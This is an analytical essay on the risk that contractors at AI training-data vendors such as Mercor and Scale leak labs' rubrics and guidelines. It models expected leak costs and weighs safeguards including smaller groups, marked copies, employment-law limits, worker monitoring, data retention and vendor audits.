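Using the same $1 million for the crowd and the experts assumes that the vendor's files are equally valuable in both cases. They probably aren't, because rubrics are easier to reuse than ratings. If a break-in at a crowd vendor did only $2 million of harm, leaks would cost $300,000 a year in total with the crowd and $1.2 million with the small expert team. Experts would then be the riskier choice, even though hackers were no more likely to get in and the contractors' own leaks cost the same.

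A break-in can also hurt several labs at once, though each would count only its own share of the damage. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest security incidents that affected more than one organisation. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The figure combines dishonest employees with hacked suppliers, but it suggests that the worst losses tend to come through people and companies that already have access.

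### Files that hundreds of people can open

N × p × v works best when each person has different material. If n people can open the same guidelines, the lab also wants to know how likely it is that at least one of them will leak the file:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People with access | At the invented expert rate (0.1%) | At the invented crowd rate (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
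| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% |

A file that 100 experts can open is about as likely to leak as one that 20 crowdworkers can open. So if vendors share files more widely because experts have better reputations, the total risk can easily be as high as it was with crowdworkers.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used this expression to model how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. He estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the FBI's unreliable forensic tests. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. For 500 people, that gives a 0.2% to 12% chance of a leak each year, well below the 39% in the table.

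These rates fit data work poorly, though. Grimes counted only leaks that made a secret public, whereas a contractor who sells a rubric tells one buyer. He also used the largest plausible number of people for each case, including all 30,000 of the agency's staff for PRISM, which makes each person look more discreet than they were. Choosing scandals that came out could have the opposite effect. His more useful conclusion is that a conspiracy that stays secret probably does so because few people know about it, not because its members are unusually discreet.

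In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes explained that his original formula held only for a group of constant size, which data projects rarely have. If a project has 100 places and replaces everyone each quarter, 400 people will have seen its guidelines by the end of the year, and those who have left can still pass on what they copied or remember. Once all 400 have had a year to leak, the chance that at least one has done so is 33% at the expert rate, compared with 10% for 100 people.

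### How good is the evidence for each number?

The number of people is the easiest input to estimate. Mercor's 30,000 hires in 2025 outnumber even the invented crowd, which weakens the case that experts are safer. With that many experts, the break-even fraction would be one seventy-fifth. But those people worked for several customers, and N should include only the people who can see one lab's files, a number that no lab publishes.

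Nobody has measured p for either group. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) reports the closest experiment for crowdworkers. The researchers offered workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open platform for small tasks, five cents to open a second task, copy the text in a picture and bring it back. The share who did so was 62.1% when the picture was an obviously fake credit card and 32.8% when it was a photograph of a card that looked real.

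That is a surprising number of people for five cents, but it isn't an estimate of p, because the workers were answering a request and most contractors will never get one. Some workers may also not have thought about what they were copying. The experiment can't show whether experts would refuse more often, because there is no known version with doctors or lawyers.

For experts, the best substitute is a group of registered professionals with public disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. One in 13 had a record of misconduct, which included regulatory and criminal offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 1% of advisers had new misconduct recorded each year. That is ten times the leak rate invented for experts, and at 1%, leaks from the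 small expert team would cost $2 million a year instead of $200,000.

Advisers handle other people's money every working day, so contractors may well leak much less often than advisers cheat. But the records cover only misconduct that somebody noticed. The rate also varies greatly between firms. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. A gap of that size between two data vendors would matter as much as the hypothetical gap between crowdworkers and experts.

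Market prices give a rough idea of v. At the usual premium for exclusivity, a lab that pays $2,000 for a task could have bought it for $400 or $500 on shared terms, so keeping it from rivals must be worth at least $1,500 to the lab. At that value, causing $100,000 of harm would take about 65 leaked tasks, or roughly two years' output for an average contractor who writes eight a quarter. An expert would have to take other people's files too to do that much harm in one leak.

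The $2,000 figure for a crowdworker's leak may also be too high. Even at 70 cents each, it would pay for almost 2,900 ratings, or several months' work for one person. If a crowdworker's leak cost only $200, the break-even fraction for the small expert team would drop from one fifth to one fiftieth.

The evidence on how often companies have security incidents is much better. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents, estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one incident in the next year, or 8.4% in the information sector. Not every incident exposes customers' files, so the invented 5% is reasonable beside those figures, although a vendor that holds several labs' secrets is an unusually attractive target.

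The cost of a break-in is far less certain. In the same study, the median loss was $603,000, but a few enormous incidents raised the mean to $14 million. Expected loss should be calculated from the mean, and 8.4% of $14 million is about $1.2 million a year. These figures mostly cover direct costs to the company that had the incident, such as lost revenue and legal claims, so they don't measure what a lab loses when its vendor's files are stolen.

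There are only rough comparisons for judging whether a break-in could do $20 million of harm. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day in April 2026, according to Kannegieter, so $20 million would cover about two weeks of their work for all customers. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. An intruder who took a large share of a lab's finished tasks could therefore do far more than $20 million of harm. One who found mostly contractors' passports would do much less harm to the lab itself.

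Averages are also hard to learn from experience when a few events cause most of the damage. Among the advisers Egan and colleagues studied, the median settlement was $40,000 and the mean was $550,000. An average of $100,000 per expert leak could mean that 99 leaks in 100 are harmless and the other one costs $10 million. At two leaks a year, a lab would have a $10 million leak about once in 50 years, so it could learn almost nothing about v from its own records.

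### What the formula leaves out

Both formulas treat leaks as independent, but people influence each other. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied mergers of advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. An adviser became more likely to commit misconduct if the new colleagues had a history of it. Contractors who know each other only through Slack probably influence each other less than people who share an office. But a vendor that ends a project overnight gives hundreds of them the same grievance at once. Leaks would then come in clusters, so there would be more years without leaks but more leaks in the bad years.

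A rival that goes looking for secrets would change p completely. If it approaches 20 experts and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one agrees. An expert with a public profile is easier to find than a worker known only by an account number, and the rival can choose the experts who have seen the most. But recruiting is risky for the rival too. If each expert has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Some workers in the Mechanical Turk experiment contacted the researchers about the suspicious task.

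Even without a recruiter, the people who see the most may be the most likely to leak. Suppose half of the small expert team could do $190,000 of harm each and the other half $10,000 each. The average is still $100,000, but if both of the year's expected leaks came from the first half, the loss would be $380,000, nearly double the $200,000 the formula gives.

However, later leaks of the same secret add little harm unless they reach a different rival. If 500 people share a file, the expected number of leaks is 0.5 at the expert rate and 2.5 at the crowd rate, but the chance of at least one leak is 39% for experts and 92% for the crowd. Counting every leak as equally harmful overstates the experts' damage by about a quarter and nearly triples the crowd's, so correcting for this makes the crowd look better.

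Combining leaked fragments adds more to the risk with crowdworkers than with experts, because each expert file is already useful by itself. Lasecki and colleagues point out that pieces of information that are harmless separately can be revealing when combined. For example, postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States. Similarly, one stolen rating is worth pennies, but a rival that bought ratings from thousands of crowdworkers could learn a lot about what a lab wants.

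The formula leaves out harm that shouldn't be measured in dollars or doesn't fall on the lab. This includes harm to ChatGPT users whose conversations contractors read, to a bank whose spreadsheet an employee uploads, and to contractors whose personal data is stolen from a vendor. Kannegieter also worries that companies will stop paying for good data if others can steal it, which would hurt the whole industry.

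Meta's behaviour suggests that labs fear leaks more than the invented figures imply. Meta stopped working with Mercor even though an expected loss of $1.2 million is trivial for a company that forecast capital spending of at least $115 billion in 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Either it thought it could lose far more than $20 million, or it was worried about a harm it couldn't put a dollar figure on.

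### The best case for each side

The argument that experts are safer depends mainly on access. A lab can decide how many experts see its files and how much each one sees. If it uses 500 experts and each can open only ten of their own tasks, together worth $15,000, the break-even fraction is $40 million ÷ $7.5 million, or about five. These experts would be safer than the crowd even if they leaked five times as often. The lab would also know their names, they would have careers to lose, and there would be fewer suspects after a leak. The crowd includes people who rent out their accounts, and perhaps many who would copy out a stranger's card number for five cents.

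Vendors don't generally work like that, though, and hundreds of experts often share the same guidelines. If an expert's leak does fifty times as much harm as a crowdworker's and there are half as many experts, each expert has to be 25 times less likely to leak for the total risk to stay the same. Hiring checks don't stop most of the people who would leak something valuable, and the threat of punishment is weak when labs seldom discover a quiet sale. About 1% of financial advisers commit misconduct each year, even though they have far more to lose. Among those who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% were working in the industry again within a year, even though any employer could check their public record.

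The second argument is stronger for the large projects that vendors run now. An established professional is probably less likely to leak than an anonymous crowdworker, but a 25-fold difference would be remarkable, and the evidence doesn't point to one. The expected harm to labs has therefore probably risen with the move to experts, even if the number of deliberate leaks has fallen. That judgement depends heavily on the invented harm per leak. If most experts could take only their own work, $100,000 would be several times too high, and the expected harm could easily have fallen instead.

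## Which safeguards suit an expert workforce, and what do they cost?

A lab can limit how many files an expert can open, though it can't do much about the expert's debts or loyalties. It can also have the vendor mark copies of files, ask experts about their other clients, or control the computers they use. These measures are easier to apply when the vendor knows its contractors by name. But several raise problems under employment or privacy law, and some create new records that hackers could steal.

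### Smaller groups and marked copies

Some OpenAI-related projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to a 404 Media report summarised in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). If each contractor had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, a figure invented for illustration, a file that all of them could open would almost certainly leak within a year.

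Smaller groups help mainly by limiting what each leak exposes. Suppose 500 experts share one manual. At the same leak rate, there is a 39% chance of a leak each year. If the vendor splits the experts into ten groups of 50 and gives each group a different tenth of the manual, the chance that some part leaks is still 39%, but the expected share of the manual that leaks falls from 39% to 5%. An investigator would also start with 50 suspects instead of 500.

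Real manuals don't divide this neatly, because much of the text explains what the client wants from everyone. Separate groups may also start to score the same mistake differently, which would leave the lab training its model on contradictory scores, so somebody has to keep the groups consistent. If each group needed one full-time coordinator on the same pay as everyone else, and contractors worked six and a half hours a week, labour costs would rise by about 12%.

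A vendor could instead give the same hours to fewer people. If they worked full time, about a sixth of the people Mercor hired in 2025 could do all of its work, so far fewer people could open the shared files. But each of them would write about six times as many tasks, so the total harm from people taking the tasks they wrote wouldn't change. Many practising doctors and lawyers also couldn't accept full-time work.

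Marking each person's copy differently makes a leaked file easier to trace, though it doesn't limit access. If a manual has ten places where either of two wordings would do, the vendor can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different versions, enough for a project of 1,000 people. Fourteen such places would be enough for 10,000. A short extract containing only four of the ten places would narrow 1,000 people down to about 60.

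Software can make the copies cheaply, but the wordings have to be interchangeable. Swapping "must" for "should" in a rubric could change which answers pass, so it is safer to mark guidelines than scoring criteria. Two contractors who compare their copies can find the marks. To trace a leak, the lab also has to see the leaked copy, which it would if a newspaper printed it but probably wouldn't if a rival trained on it. Marking is therefore more likely to expose someone like the source for the Project Lily story than a contractor who quietly sells rubrics.

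### Other clients and waiting periods

Asking contractors about their other clients could identify some who might take one lab's methods to another. According to its legal help page, Mercor already requires people to confirm that their profile, including their work history, is correct before they sign an offer. Adding a question about other AI projects would cost almost nothing.

The answers would often be incomplete, because many contractors don't know who their clients were. Public profiles don't help much either. Under Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies*, people may list Mercor on LinkedIn but not its client, so another vendor can see that someone has trained AI models but not for which client.

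A neutral clearing house could avoid this problem. Each vendor would submit a contractor's identity, a code for the lab, and the subject and dates of the project, and would learn only whether a new assignment conflicted with an old one. No such service is known to exist. Its database would show which experts had worked for which lab, and a rival could use that to decide whom to approach, so it would need better security than several vendors have had.

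Once a vendor knows about a conflict, it can wait before putting the person on a rival's project in the same field. Waiting a few months would do most to protect knowledge of a model's current weaknesses, which the lab may fix in its next version, and much less to protect a good rubric. The vendor could offer the person other work in the meantime or pay them to wait. An average Mercor contractor earns about $7,200 in three months.

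A vendor can generally choose who works on its own projects, but forbidding contractors to work for other labs is much harder in California, where Mercor, Scale AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024 these clauses have been void regardless of where the worker signed them, and an employer that puts one in an employee's contract commits a civil violation. Confidentiality agreements remain valid.

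The law is less clear about work for two labs at the same time. California courts have let employers forbid current staff to compete with them, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that courts should judge restraints between businesses by their effect on competition. An independent contractor fits neither category well. Mercor's help page mentions non-compete and exclusivity clauses but doesn't quote them, and Mercor won't amend its terms for individuals. Outside California, most states enforce reasonable non-competes to some degree, and a federal court in Texas struck down a national ban in 2024 before it took effect.

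### When control makes a contractor an employee

A ban on other clients has a second cost, because it can help contractors claim the rights of employees. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things, known as the ABC test:

- A: The company doesn't control how the person does the work.
- B: The work lies outside the company's usual business.
- C: The person has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

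A data vendor may struggle to show that writing training tasks lies outside its usual business, whatever it does about security. Supervising contractors closely makes it harder to deny controlling them, and requiring exclusivity makes it harder to argue that they have independent practices. Some experts come under different rules. For certain work by practising lawyers licensed in California, for example, courts use an older multi-factor test in which control matters most, though it isn't obvious that writing rubrics counts as practising law.

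No court is known to have ruled on whether a data vendor's contractors are really employees. Benzinga reported that a December 2024 lawsuit accused Scale of violating the ABC test and called its control over contractors "Orwellian". Scale has since settled claims of this kind without admitting liability, and Mercor wants an arbitrator to decide the case against it. Arbitration is usually private, so even if Mercor lost, other vendors might not learn whether their own contractors count as employees.

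Managed computers raise the same problem. The vendor supplies a locked laptop, or a virtual desktop that runs on a server and sends the contractor only a picture of the screen. Either can block downloads and outside chatbots, which would make it harder to leak project material by pasting it into a chatbot. That may be the most common kind of leak in the trade. One contractor on OpenAI-related work told 404 Media that colleagues use AI "all the time", and Mercor responded that it immediately removes anyone it catches, according to International Business Times. A managed computer wouldn't stop anyone from photographing the screen or remembering a rubric.

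Contractors often use their own machines, and some job advertisements require them to. At an assumed $1,000 each, laptops for the 30,000 people Mercor hired in 2025 would cost $30 million, before shipping and losses. A virtual desktop suits short projects better, because sending a laptop makes little sense when a project may end in two days. Supplying equipment can also count as evidence that the worker is an employee.

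Safeguards for departing workers are easier to apply to employees than to contractors. Counihan and colleagues advise AI companies to recover departing employees' devices, check security logs and require a sworn statement. A vendor can ask contractors for the same statement and check its own logs, but it has no device to recover if the contractors used their own.

Direct employment removes much of this conflict. An employer can supervise closely, supply the computer and forbid a second AI job while the person works there. In California, it still can't stop them from joining a rival afterwards. Mercor's job listing *Compliance Program Manager* offers employment through Cincinnatus, a company that runs payroll and benefits, so Mercor already has a way to employ at least some people.

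Putting workers on a US payroll would add 7.65% to wages for the employer's share of federal payroll taxes. For all of Mercor's 2.5 million hours a quarter, at $86 an hour, that would come to about $16 million, and benefits and pay for slack periods would cost more. The expense is probably worthwhile for a core team that writes the manuals and reviews everyone's work, because those people see the most, but it is much harder to justify for a cardiologist who writes eight tasks.

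### The complaints about monitoring

Vendors already watch contractors closely, though mainly to catch people who bill for work they haven't done. Mercor uses a tool called Insightful, which takes a few screenshots an hour while a contractor's timer is running, according to Mercor's conduct rules. Insightful's marketing piece *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling* puts the fraud this prevents at up to $9 million a week. That looks high, since Mercor has said it pays contractors about $14 million a week.

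Screenshots are less useful against leaks, because a contractor can stop the timer before copying the guidelines, although the service that stores the files may still log the download. Since July 2026 Mercor has also blocked sign-ins through VPNs and proxies, with no individual exceptions. This may not stop someone like Felix, the man who wanted to run a Spanish resident's account on Scale's Outlier platform, because his proxy used a real home connection.

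On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays the account of Reuters, which saw the complaints. Up to 19 trackers allegedly follow people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. The complaints also object to repeated identity checks that require a video of the worker's face.

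Scale rejected the allegations the next day. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), the company said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. It said the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidentiality and make sure people are paid correctly. It also said that workers switch on the screen recorder themselves, and that it doesn't sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator is known to have ruled on the complaints.

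Under a notice from August 2026, Outlier can capture a worker's screen about once a minute on some projects. Workers who refuse can't do paid sessions on those projects, though they can look for work on others. Their agreement may not matter much legally, because, as Popular AI points out, Scale relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than consent for this recording. Scale therefore has to weigh its needs against the workers' rights. Protecting a client's secrets is a serious reason to record a screen, but a poor reason to send data to advertisers.

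That part of the complaint should worry labs too. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports the allegation that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people trained AI, and that it sent out details of the page along with the worker's identifiers. If a page's title or address included a project's name, the advertising companies could receive it. One of them is Meta, Facebook's owner, which competes with several of Scale's customers. Nobody has shown that this happened. A keystroke record would be even more sensitive, since it could contain the rubric as the expert typed it.

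Plaintiffs suing Mercor make similar claims about screenshots. They allege that Mercor monitors contractors' computers and shares the data with clients and, in one suit, that it illegally passed background checks to partners, according to Bindley. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Insightful advertises that AI labs as well as Mercor get "visibility into what workers are doing", which gives some support to the allegation of sharing, though it could mean summaries of hours rather than pictures of screens. The claim about background checks may be hard to settle, because how federal law on such checks applies to contractors is "an unsettled area", a lawyer at a screening firm told SHRM, an association for human resources staff.

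### Records worth stealing

Every screenshot and identity check adds to the files that hackers could steal from a vendor, as they apparently did from Mercor. The simplest protection is to delete such files early. Practice varies a good deal:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary screen images from Outlier | Seven days, unless Scale picks them for an investigation |
| Screen video from Outlier | Up to 90 days, with some exceptions |
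| Scale's identity-check data | Up to two years after the worker's last contact |
| Identity data at Atheneum, an expert network | As long as the expert stays a member |

The first three rows come from Popular AI's account of Scale's notices and the last from Atheneum's *Privacy Policy Notice*.

At one screenshot a minute, someone who works ten hours a week generates 600 a week. If Scale deleted them after seven days, a thief would find about 600 of that person's screenshots, compared with more than 30,000 if Scale kept them for a year. Some could show the worker's other tabs and messages as well as the task.

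Deleting passports early would make a similar difference. A vendor that hires 30,000 people a year and keeps their documents for two years after they leave always holds at least 60,000 people's documents. If it deleted them 30 days after each check, it would hold about 2,500 people's documents at a time. It could still keep a record of who passed and when, which is all it needs for most purposes.

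A vendor that deletes these files can no longer compare a new applicant's face with the faces of people it has banned, unless it keeps data on the banned people. It would also need new documents for each repeat check, and Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) provides for checks "at regular intervals". In the United States a vendor can't delete everything, because it must keep tax forms, which often include a Social Security number.

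Another option is to leave the data with a specialist. Mercor says it doesn't store what people submit for background checks, because the screening firms handle that information. But a screening firm that serves many companies is itself a tempting target. Contractors can also struggle to tell which company keeps which data. Persona, which checks identities for Scale, deletes face measurements once a check is complete, according to its *Controller Privacy Policy*. But when Persona works on behalf of a business, its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) refers people to that business's own privacy terms.

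### What official rules require

Official rules on AI security barely cover this workforce. The main European text, published in July 2025, is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to an unreleased model's weights or to the systems that control such access. A doctor who writes rubrics in a browser normally has neither kind of access, so the requirement doesn't apply. Signatories must also secure the software through which people reach the weights of unreleased models. This second requirement might affect the page on which a contractor tests a new model, but it is meant to prevent theft of the model rather than the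 tasks.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, similarly requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not how they protect training tasks. The labs' own policies also focus on protecting models. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, for example, it concentrated on the weights and required two people to approve access to them. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published safety frameworks also concentrate on the theft of powerful models.

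This is a sensible priority, but it leaves the protection of rubrics, guidelines and project plans to private contracts between labs and vendors, which may be much stricter than anything the labs publish. The European law that applies most directly to data workers is privacy law, which protects the workers' personal information rather than the lab's secrets.

### Auditing the vendor

A lab that relies on a contract needs a way to check that the vendor is keeping to it. An auditor can look for documents with open links, try to open one customer's files from another customer's team, and check whether the vendor deletes what it promised to delete. A competent auditor would probably have found the files that Scale and Surge left on the web. An auditor couldn't have predicted that hackers would poison LiteLLM, but an audit might have reduced what Mercor's stolen keys could open. One suit against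 Mercor seeks court-ordered annual security audits, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*.

In the invented example with a 5% yearly chance of a $20 million break-in, an audit that lowered the chance to 4% would be worth $200,000 a year to a single lab. Several labs could share the audit's cost, because they use the same few vendors. Unlike screen recording, an audit doesn't require a new store of personal data or give contractors another reason to claim they are employees.

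The auditor may have to see several labs' confidential files to do the job properly. Labs should therefore ask the audit firm about its other clients and limit what its staff can copy, just as they would with an expert contractor.
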